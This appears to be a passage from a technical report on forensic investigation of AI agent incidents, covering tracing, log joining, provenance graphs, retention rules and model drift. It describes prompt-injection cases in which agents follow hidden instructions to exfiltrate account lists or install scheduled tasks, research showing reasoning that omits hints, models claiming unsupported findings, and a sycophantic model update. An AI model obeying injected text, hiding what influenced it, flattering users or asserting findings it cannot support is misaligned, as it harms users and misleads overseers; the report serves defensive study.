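*Tail sampling* decides whether to keep a run's trace after the run has finished, so it can keep every run that was slow or had an error. The run that sent the wrong email would probably meet neither condition. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, propose recording more detail when something anomalous happens, alongside ordinary sampling. That would catch the run if someone had defined an unusually large database result as an anomaly.

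OpenTelemetry's conventions partly solve this by letting developers add a hook that uploads prompts and replies to separate storage. The instrumentation should run this hook even when it doesn't sample the span. The retailer could then drop 95% of its spans and still have the text of every model call.

Traces can also lose part of a long result, because monitoring systems limit the size of an attribute and the conventions let instrumentation shorten individual messages. If the limit is 4,000 characters and a row takes 300, the trace keeps only the first 13 of the 40 rows. The row that the model copied into the email might have been the 27th. A hurried reader could also conclude that the tool had returned only 13 rows, so the instrumentation should record the original length whenever it shortens a result.

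### Links that break between organisations

Sending `traceparent` to another company links the two companies' traces only if the other company's software reads it. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the documentation of an agent toolkit, describes a client that adds the trace identifiers to its outgoing tool calls, but the toolkit's server side covers only servers in the same process. If an outside supplier's server doesn't read the identifiers, it may still record the call, but under an unrelated identifier.

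A retry can make it harder to match the application's trace to the supplier's log, even when both sides cooperate. The July revision of MCP removed the means to resume a broken response over HTTP and now requires the client to send the request again with a new identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One tool call by the model could therefore appear in the supplier's log as two calls with different identifiers. A repeated database query only inflates the count, but a repeated call to an email tool could send a second email.

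The trace usually doesn't record the model provider's internal work. The operator's `chat` span starts when the request leaves and ends when the reply arrives. The span includes the provider's identifier for the reply, which the retailer can quote when asking the provider to look up the call.

### Can the model's written reasoning explain its action?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. If span 17 contained a line such as "the customer's order is in row 27", the investigator could check row 27 and might find the mistake within a minute.

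However, the model's reasoning is often unavailable because some providers return only a summary or withhold it entirely. According to Greptime, version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, so a trace can show that the model wrote 1,200 tokens of reasoning without including the reasoning itself.

Even when the operator has the model's reasoning, that reasoning may omit what mattered most. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

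A hint is fairly similar to a hidden instruction in an attachment, because both are text that changes what the model does. But the experiment used models from early 2025, and a hint can change a multiple-choice answer without the model having to work anything out. An agent that has to plan a database query around an instruction may be more likely to mention the instruction in its chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) gives some support for this more optimistic view. It found that a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought detects various kinds of misbehaviour much better than one that reads only its actions and outputs.

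Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring chains of thought for signs of unsafe plans before an agent acts. Such monitoring can tolerate some missing reasoning, because catching even half of the unsafe plans is useful. Missing reasoning is a bigger problem when investigating a single run. If the retailer's model wrote that it was following the attachment's instruction, and the attachment contains that instruction, the investigator has strong evidence that the attachment influenced the model. But the investigator can't rule out that influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention the attachment.

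### What it costs to keep and read the text

The amount of storage a trace needs depends heavily on how the instrumentation stores prompts. Because every model call repeats the earlier messages, a trace that saves each input in full saves the same text many times. In the retailer's run, the three inputs total 13,800 tokens, although the last one has only 7,500.

The waste grows with the square of the run's length. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens to the prompt, the saved inputs total *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, this is 5.05 million tokens, about 50 times the size of the final prompt. Storing each message once and putting references on the spans avoids most of this duplication. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry dropped an earlier design that recorded every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced too many events, which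 were hard to search.

Captured text also creates a privacy risk. With content capture switched on, the retailer's trace would hold the orders of every customer in the 40 rows. If every engineer who investigates slow responses can open the trace, it exposes those customers' data to more people than the wrong email did. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage partly because it allows separate access controls, so engineers could see the timings but not the orders.

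Reading the traces may cost more than storing them. If a person spent two minutes on each of the retailer's 1,000 daily tickets, the work would take about 33 hours a day and need about four full-time staff. More alerts alone don't solve this. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff at security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

Automatic review can add little to computing costs if most runs get only a light check. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the classifiers that check the outputs of Anthropic's models once added 23% to computing costs and now add about 1%, because a light first check covers everything and a heavier analysis runs only on what that check flags. But those classifiers look for policy violations, and the retailer's email was a polite message about a parcel. A check would have to compare it with the ticket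 to find anything wrong.

### Selective or complete capture

Supporters of selective capture argue that large volumes of data can make investigations harder. CNCF's *The signal in the storm* (2025) observes that teams collect more logs and traces than ever but still struggle to work out what broke, where and why. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to match the level of monitoring to each agent's risk and to leave out some reasoning steps and tool calls.

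The argument for complete capture is that nobody can tell in advance which run will matter. The wrong email looked like any other until a customer complained, and running the agent again might not reproduce it. Srikumar and Nguyen's own defence of monitoring supports this argument, since they write that constraints on agents work only for failures a company can predict and that monitoring exists for the others. Choosing which tool calls to log also depends on predicting which ones will go wrong.

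Complete capture seems the better choice for the retailer. Its agent's runs are short, so the text takes up little space, and the agent can read every customer's orders and send emails without approval. The full text should go into a restricted store, outside the monitoring system engineers use every day. Selective capture makes more sense for an agent that works for hours on public web pages, since it might produce thousands of times as much text with less at stake.

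The retailer could also add its own attributes to every trace to record whether the database query named a customer number, how many rows came back, and how many different customers they belonged to. These attributes take up a few dozen bytes, contain no one's order history, and would have shown on the first day whether the tool had returned more than the model requested. The scaffold could also check them before sending the email and hold the reply for human review if the rows belong to more than one customer.

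## How can records from different layers be joined into one account?

The attributes that the scaffold adds to its traces don't cover what the supplier's server or the customer database did, and a bug in the scaffold could make those attributes wrong. The retailer therefore has to combine its traces with records kept by other programs and other companies, and show that entries in separate records refer to the same event.

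A more detailed trace wouldn't solve this by itself. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, found that tools can record each component in detail and still miss the links between components. Investigators often start with less detail. According to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), they mainly have the agent's sequence of observations and actions, plus the application's source code. Logs of individual function calls are often incomplete because developers didn't foresee which calls would matter, or switched off full logging to save time or protect privacy.

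### Linking a model's replies to a machine's actions

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that records both what a model wrote and what the machine then did, without changes to the agent's code. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel starts every process, opens every file and makes every network connection, so eBPF can record these events even if the agent doesn't log them.

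AgentSight works in four steps:

1. **Read the model traffic.** A program hands its text to an encryption library before sending it, and gets decrypted text back from the same library. AgentSight copies the text at that point, so it needs no decrypting proxy.
2. **Record system events.** Other probes record when the agent starts a program, opens a file or connects to a server. A filter follows the tree of processes that the agent started and discards everything else.
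3. **Link the two.** AgentSight looks at which process acted, whether it acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and whether a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.
4. **Interpret the result.** A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they look suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In one, they asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged an attack. In another case, a research agent kept running a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the last case, 3,153 merged events from six coding agents showed agents waiting for files that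 others had locked. The cases show that AgentSight can capture such chains of events, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it links the wrong events or raises a false alarm.

The stated overhead of under 3% is an average across three tasks. Zheng and colleagues timed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on each task, with three runs each. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for reading a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling it.

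On the retailer's server, AgentSight could record the policy search, which a network monitor misses. The process tree would be less useful if one process handled all 20 active tickets, because every action would belong to that same process. AgentSight would then have to separate the runs by time and content.

Its probes also run in the kernel of a single machine. They could capture the request to the supplier and the 40 rows that came back, but not what the supplier's server or the database did in between. If the retailer used a hosted agent service, it couldn't install the probes, because it wouldn't control the machine.

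The project's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, describes a newer version of the tool than the paper does. This version saves each recorded session for later searches and exports model calls as OpenTelemetry spans. Live recording through eBPF requires Linux and administrator rights. It doesn't work for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so AgentSight reads Cursor's own session files instead. Those files are weaker evidence than kernel events, because a faulty or compromised agent may have written them incorrectly. eunomia-bpf warns users to treat the captured data as sensitive, since it can include prompts and replies.

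### Effects that appear after the run

An agent can write something to disk that causes harm hours later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to install an hourly scheduled task. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the task and opens a connection to the attacker's machine. AgentSight would not link this connection to the agent, because the scheduler isn't part of the agent's process tree and an hour is far longer than the half-second window.

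AgentLoupe attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes that label on to whatever the exchange affects. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. In the scheduled-task test, AgentLoupe traced the final connection back to the exchange that produced the script. In another test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file, a later session read and followed it, and the label linked the two sessions.

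*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also tracks labels through processes and files, but it doesn't read the model's traffic. The tool can therefore show that a file from an agent led to a later action, but not which prompt led to the file. The tool added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0%, and AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5% on the same tasks.

Labels can spread too far. If an agent writes to a file that every program on the machine reads, every program soon carries the agent's label, and the label no longer distinguishes anything. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and keeping a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread. Cui and colleagues deliberately accept some unnecessary labeling. When a process ends, its parent receives the label even if no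 data passed between them.

The retailer has little need for such tools because its agent can't run commands and keeps no memory between tickets. The tools matter much more for a coding agent that can write scripts.

### Records that data owners hold

If the customer-records team has switched on audit logging, it can supply information that the scaffold's server can't. A database audit log typically lists the account, the time, the statement run and the tables involved, but usually not the rows returned.

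The statement could confirm or rule out one of the four candidate causes. Suppose the scaffold's records show that the model requested customer 20417 and that the scaffold passed on that number unchanged, but the audit log shows a search for every customer number beginning with 204. Only the supplier's server sits between the scaffold and the database, so that server must have widened the search. The retailer could establish this without seeing the supplier's change history. If the database had searched for 20417 alone and still returned other people's orders, the retailer would have to consider another cause, such as several customers' orders filed under one number by mistake.

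Document stores can keep similar logs of who opened which file and when. For the retailer, such a log might identify the version of the delivery policy that the agent searched. It would usually show that the agent's account opened a document, but not which passage the scaffold put in the prompt.

Companies often log changes to data but not reads, because reads are far more common. This works badly for agents that answer questions. The wrong email, for example, began with a read, and nothing in the customer database changed.

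### Why each agent needs its own identity

An audit log can identify who made a request only by the account used. If the agent used an employee's account, its queries would look like hers, and the retailer couldn't block the agent without locking her out. If two agents shared an account, the log couldn't show which of them had read the orders. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and credential.

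Giving each agent its own identity doesn't distinguish between that agent's runs. To do that, the retailer could issue a token for each ticket that expires when the run ends. The token's number would appear in every log that records credentials and would serve as a second run identifier. The token could also limit the agent to the narrower access that would have prevented the wrong email. The token will help in the audit log only if the supplier's server passes it on to the database. If the server connects with its own account, the log will show only that account.

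Identity records should also show who gave the agent its authority. SC Media, a trade publication on cybersecurity, recommends tracing this *delegation chain* backwards from the agent that acted, through any agents that assigned it work, to the person who authorised the first one. Investigators who skip this step may restrict the wrong agent while the one that issued the instructions keeps running. SC Media suggests testing whether a company can produce the complete chain for any active credential within two minutes.

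For the retailer the chain is short, since one person in the support department approved one agent. The credential's history is more useful because it would show who granted access to every customer's orders and whether anyone had asked for that much access. Where a proxy holds the credentials, as in Anthropic's hosted service, the proxy has to keep this record because the scaffold never handles the token.

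### Joining the records of the wrong email

Four kinds of key can connect the retailer's records: a run identifier, a credential, a time and a content hash. A *content hash* is a short string computed from a piece of text. Identical texts always produce the same hash, and with a modern method, different texts almost never do. Two companies can therefore check that they hold the same text by comparing hashes, without sending each other the text.

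The table continues the invented trace, with the run identifier shortened to 7c41. Here the retailer has one credential for the whole agent, not one for each ticket.

| Record | Run identifier | Credential | Time | Content hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold's trace and stored text | 7c41 | ticket-agent | Query 14:06:47.8; email 14:07:01.4 | The 40 rows; the email |
| Supplier's request log | 7c41, if the server reads it | ticket-agent | 14:06:47.9 | The 40 rows |
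| Database audit log | None | ticket-agent | 14:06:50.0 | None |
| Mail service's log | None | support mailbox | 14:07:02.1 | The email |

The run identifier joins the scaffold's query to the supplier's log entry, and the matching hash confirms that the scaffold received the same 40 rows that the supplier returned. The credential shows that the agent's account ran the database statement, but 20 active runs share that account, so the statement has to be matched to this run by its time and contents. The email's hash connects the model's text to the message that the mail service delivered.

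Two hashes match only if the texts are identical. If the mail service adds a footer, the hashes will differ even though the customer received every word the model wrote. The records can still be joined if the scaffold also stores the message identifier that the mail service returns.

The joined records make some claims about the email certain, or nearly so, and leave others as inferences.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
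|---|---|---|
| The model asked for one customer | Text of its tool call | Recorded |
| The supplier returned 40 rows to this run | Run identifier and matching hash | Recorded |
| The supplier's server widened the search | Model's request compared with the database statement | Nearly certain once the statement is matched to this run |
| The model received all 40 rows | Stored prompt | Recorded |
| The customer received the model's text | Matching hash or message identifier | Recorded |
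| The other customer's history came from row 27 | Same text in the row and the email | Inferred, but strongly |
| The old model version would have asked for clarification | None of these records | Unknown until someone tests it |

If the model had sent a broad query instead, the joined records would clear the supplier but leave the reason for the query open.

### When an identifier is missing

If the supplier's server ignores the run identifier, the investigator can still use the hash of the 40 rows to match the call to the run, because another ticket is unlikely to have returned exactly the same rows. If the supplier keeps no hashes either, the investigator has only the shared credential and the time to go on.

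It is then tempting to choose the most plausible match. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they reconstruct an agent's actions. The agents worked in a simulated bank and noted which inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3". A separate table matched each label to a record. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could identify the cited record without that table.

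When Yun and colleagues withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have answered that the evidence was insufficient. Instead, it named a record in 26 of those 28 cases, and 22 of these unsupported answers happened to be correct. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which 12 happened to be correct. With the table, Sonnet gave correct, supported answers in 24 cases and Luna in 21.

Of Sonnet's 26 guesses, 22 were right, but an investigator without the table couldn't have told which ones. Agreement between the models wouldn't have shown this either, since they sometimes made the same unsupported claim. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in every case, with or without the table. Ordinary matching code is therefore a better choice for joining records wherever exact keys exist, and a language model can help suggest where else to look.

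*HunterAgent* (2026) combines the two for attacks in which the intruder deleted logs. A language model proposes links, and an ordinary program accepts a link only if surviving records share an identifier, such as a file number or a parent process number. After a targeted deletion of 70% of the logs, the system found fewer of the real links, but its precision stayed above 84%, and 95.7% of investigations stopped safely instead of inventing a chain. The retailer can follow the same rule by leaving any link without a shared identifier unconfirmed and noting which record would confirm it.

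### When two clocks disagree

In the example, the database's clock runs about two seconds fast. Its log records the query at 14:06:50.0, but the third model call, whose prompt already contained the rows, began at 14:06:48.5. If both times were correct, the model would have received the rows before the database looked them up.

An investigator can estimate the difference from requests that contain one another. The scaffold's database call ran from 47.8 to 48.4 seconds past 14:06, and the supplier logged its part from 47.9 to 48.3. The supplier's work must fall inside the scaffold's call. If the supplier's clock is *d* seconds ahead, then

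47.9 − *d* ≥ 47.8 and 48.3 − *d* ≤ 48.4

so *d* lies between −0.1 and 0.1 seconds. If the database logged its statement from 50.0 to 50.2, the same reasoning puts its clock between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds ahead of the supplier's. This works only if the entries really do belong to the same request, so the investigator should measure the difference on a run from a quiet hour, when no other run could have produced them.

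Uncorrected clock differences make records hardest to match when the system is busy. With 20 runs active, each lasting 21.3 seconds and making one query, the database receives about 0.94 queries a second. If the clocks agree, the investigator can search just the 0.6 seconds of the scaffold's call. Assuming that queries arrive at random, the chance that no other query falls in that window is e^(−0.94 × 0.6), or about 57%. If the clocks could differ by up to two seconds in either direction, the window grows to 4.6 seconds and the chance drops to about 1%. At the retailer's average rate of 1,000 tickets a day, the chance would be about 95% even with the longer window. Matching by time alone may therefore work well in testing but fail on the busiest day of the year. A token for each ticket would work in both cases.

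### Following data through a provenance graph

Once the records are joined, the retailer can arrange them as a *provenance graph*, which shows how each piece of data came about. The web standard W3C PROV describes such graphs in terms of things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends this standard to workflows that include AI agents, using the Model Context Protocol.

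An investigator can follow the retailer's graph backwards from the email to find everything that could have influenced it. The third model call produced the email, using the 40 rows that the database call returned. The second model call produced the request for those rows, using the ticket, the attachment's text and the policy passage.

Following the graph forwards from the database is just as useful. The 40 rows went to the supplier, the scaffold, the model provider and the store that holds the captured prompts, and part of that data went into the email. The retailer needs this list of destinations to judge whose data left the company and which copies to delete.

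The links in such a graph vary in strength. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a review of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group links by origin. Software records some as they happen, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent itself declares the rest, for instance by citing a source. They consider declared links the weakest, because an agent may cite a document it never used. Order in time doesn't count as a link, since one step can follow another without depending on it.

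Wang and colleagues also distinguish between using something and depending on it. The third model call used all 40 rows in the sense that they were in the prompt, but the email may have depended on only one of them. The scaffold can record use automatically, whereas showing dependence requires an experiment, such as removing row 27 and running the step again.

A graph can also make gaps visible. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime for agents, checks each recorded action against a list of the records it should have and reports any that are missing. Its developers don't claim that its links show why a model acted. For the wrong email, a similar check might report that the supplier's log entry was missing, so that nobody would assume the step never happened.

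### Two lists of what to keep

Two published lists set out what information companies should keep. Ezell and colleagues, who want to establish the causes of incidents, group it into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They separate what belongs in every incident report from more sensitive material that a company should keep and share with investigators on request. SC Media lists six "response objects" for teams that have to contain an incident quickly.

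| Information | Ezell and colleagues | SC Media |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | Complete inputs of the model and every other component | Prompt and context |
| Actions | Complete outputs, attempted tool actions and errors | Action log with decision trace |
| Model's written reasoning | Keep it | Optional |
| Versions and settings | Exact version, settings and change logs | Configuration snapshot |
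| Training | Data, feedback and methods behind each new version | Not listed |
| Tools | Version, instructions, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Tool and capability inventory |
| Authority | How the agent gained access to each tool | Authority and delegation record |
| Later effects | Partly covered by the tool's state | Output and downstream propagation log |

The lists disagree most clearly about the model's written reasoning. SC Media advises against making it a required record, because most production systems don't expose the model's internal reasoning. It recommends a *decision trace* instead, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what came back. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the reasoning despite its limits as evidence. The retailer should keep the reasoning when the provider supplies it, but shouldn't depend on it.

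SC Media's list better covers what happens after the run. An agent that changes a database record may trigger other automated processes, which would be missing from a log that ends with the agent's last action. The list by Ezell and colleagues covers causes inside the model better, but the retailer can't keep most of that information because only the developer has it.

### A minimum record

A minimum record should contain only items needed to answer an important question. Combining the two lists with the failures described so far gives eight such items.

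| Item | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| A run identifier sent with every request, and a table linking it to other systems' identifiers | Confusing two runs that were active together |
| The agent's own credential, its permissions and who granted them | Blaming an employee or restricting the wrong agent |
| The original inputs and the exact text of every model call | Losing the evidence when the provider deletes its copy or the scaffold shortens the conversation |
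| Full arguments and results of every tool call, with row counts | Mistaking a changed tool for a badly written query |
| Versions of the model, system prompt, scaffold and tool descriptions | Overlooking a change shortly before the incident |
| Start and end times, with regular checks of clock differences | Putting events in the wrong order or matching the wrong entries |
| Confirmation from the system that carried out the action | Assuming that an email went out, or missing a duplicate |
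| Notes of anything sampled, shortened, removed or not recorded | Treating missing evidence as proof that nothing happened |

Version records matter mainly because they let someone test later whether a change made a difference.

The list leaves out kernel events because the retailer's agent has only a few tools, all of which pass through the scaffold. For an agent that can run any command, the list should include them, because a script can do many things that never appear in a tool call. The list also leaves out database audit logs, because they belong to someone else. The retailer should agree in advance with the customer-records team and the supplier on what each will log, how long they will keep the logs and how quickly they will hand them over.

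### Protecting the record from changes

A complete record is of limited use if its holder could have edited it. None of the monitoring and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues compared was reported to protect records against later changes. A reader therefore has to trust the record's holder, which after an incident is often a company whose interests the record could harm.

A *hash chain* makes changes detectable. Each entry's hash covers the entry's own text and the hash before it:

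h(n) = H(h(n−1), r(n))

Here r(n) is entry number *n* and H is the hashing method. If someone alters entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every later one. That person could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. If anyone then changed an earlier entry, the recalculated hash would not match the outside party's copy.

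A chain doesn't guarantee that the original entry was accurate. If the scaffold logged one email but sent two, the chain would preserve the error. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

Chains can conflict with privacy law, because deleting a customer's data would break them. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. If an entry is short, such as a customer number, someone could work out the entry by hashing every possible value and comparing the results, so the retailer should mix a secret random value into each hash and delete that value along with the text.

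### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when agents have riskier uses, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions, even before anything has gone wrong.

The default retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In a similar case, a provider's 30-day copy would have been deleted more than a month before the operator discovered the problem. Three to six months would be a more sensible starting point for the retailer, although data protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. It could delete the customers' text after that period and keep identifiers, times, row counts and hashes for longer. These could still show when unusually large results began, though not what they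 contained.

If the provider agrees to store nothing, fewer companies hold customers' data, but the operator then has the only copy of each prompt and reply. Investigators can't compare it with another copy to check whether the operator changed or lost something. Ezell and colleagues accept that thorough investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some risks, such as misuse. An operator with such an agreement should start its hash chain on the first day, because a chain added later can't convincingly protect older records.

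Whatever the retention period, the retailer should suspend automatic deletion as soon as it learns of an incident, and ask the provider, the supplier and the data owner to do the same. A request made after day 30 will probably be too late to save the provider's copy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

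These duties start on the same postponed dates as incident reporting for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They wouldn't cover the retailer's support agent, but from the earlier date they would cover an agent that screened job applicants for the same company.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act sets out the purposes of the logs and leaves the choice of fields to technical standards and the provider. It doesn't expressly require a run identifier shared between companies, a separate credential for each agent or protection of the logs against later changes.

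## Why do model upgrades and drift make the cause hard to find?

The retailer's joined records did not settle one claim about the wrong email, that the old version of the model would have asked for clarification if given the same 40 rows. Testing this requires a *replay* of the run, which means running the agent again from a recorded point, either unchanged or with one element altered. The result is informative only if the investigator knows what else has changed since the original run, and much of what can change belongs to other companies.

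### What can change between a good run and a bad one

A model *snapshot* is one fixed set of trained weights with its own version name. An agent's behaviour can change when it switches to another snapshot, but it can also change while the snapshot stays the same.

| What changes | Example | Who sees the change directly | What the retailer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The provider releases helper-7.1 | Provider | Release notes, and the version name in each reply |
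| Alias | The provider points helper-latest at helper-7.1 | Provider | The new version name, if the trace keeps it |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider updates a compiler or moves requests to other chips | Provider | Usually nothing except different answers |
| System prompt | A developer adds a rule about short emails | Operator | The full text |
| Scaffold | A new release drops old tool results sooner, or asks the model for less reasoning | Operator | The code and its history |
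| Tool | The supplier rewrites a description or changes a filter | Supplier | The description and the results, but not the code |
| Stored data | The customer-records team merges two customers' files | Data owner | Only what a query returns |
| Memory | An earlier run leaves a misleading note | Operator | Nothing to check, since this agent keeps no memory |

A company that buys a finished agent sees less than this, because the vendor also controls the system prompt and the scaffold.

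An *upgrade* is a deliberate change to a model, prompt, scaffold or tool. *Drift* is a change in an agent's behaviour over time that its operator did not deliberately make. One event can be both. Moving the alias to helper-7.1 was an upgrade by the provider but drift for the retailer, which had changed nothing.

An error can also occur by chance, without any change to the agent. If the agent always had a 2% chance of picking the wrong row from a long list, the email may be one of those errors. Upgrades and drift can change the error rate, while randomness alone leaves it steady, but investigators can't estimate a rate from a single email.

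In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these were openly different versions, so the study measured upgrades rather than unannounced change.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. It monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took around 24 hours.

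Anyone investigating a conversation from that week would need to know these times. Someone who used ChatGPT on Saturday and again on Monday morning may have been using the same weights with a different system prompt. By Tuesday night, the weights had changed too.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but neither test revealed its sycophancy. The users' approval was weak evidence because an overly agreeable model is likely to win it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression.

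Returning to the earlier version restored more balanced answers, which is strong evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it remains uncertain which part. OpenAI suggests, in what it calls an early assessment, that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. To separate the changes' effects, OpenAI would have had to train versions that left some of them out, and it doesn't mention doing so in its account. Four changes that may interact make 16 possible combinations, each requiring its own training run.

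### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude:

- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
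- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer could contain Thai characters.
- In the same week, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The system could then lose the most probable next token.

Users noticed the problem first, but their complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints also seemed to contradict one another, because some people had persistent trouble while others saw nothing unusual. This happened because once a request had gone to the wrong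 server, the same user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August, believing it had fixed the underlying fault.

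The evidence for a cause varied by bug and by model. Engineers isolated the compiler bug in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, and they confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Claude Opus 3, they had user reports consistent with the bug. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

The postmortem mentions no change in model names, so an operator's traces from those weeks would probably have shown the same version as in July. Customers also had to wait for an explanation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes, and the details followed on 17 September. An operator whose agent failed on 6 August could have read about the routing bug six weeks later, which is longer than the 30 days Anthropic now normally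 keeps prompts and replies.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

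- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users faced very long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
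- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Because the changes started at different times and affected different users, together they looked like a general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes also made the reasoning bug harder to find: an internal-only experiment, and a new way of displaying reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug.

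Anthropic identified the prompt's effect through *ablation*, which means removing one element at a time and repeating the tests. Weeks of testing before the release had found no decline, but on one evaluation in a broader set, both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 3% lower with the new instruction. Anthropic had announced the effort setting inside the product but misjudged how users would feel about the tradeoff.

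None of the three changes affected companies that called the same models from their own scaffolds, so two customers could honestly have given opposite reports about Opus 4.6 on the same day.

Customers may have very little information during a fault. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, listed three affected services but gave no cause in its first update. An operator who read it could note the time and save its own records, but could not yet tell whether its agent's errors were related to the fault.

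### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Some of the variation between runs is intentional. A language model gives every possible next token a score, *z*. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities using a setting called *temperature*, *T*, and then draws a token at random:

P(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens. A lower temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but on a provider's shared servers it often doesn't.

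Rounding is part of the reason. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

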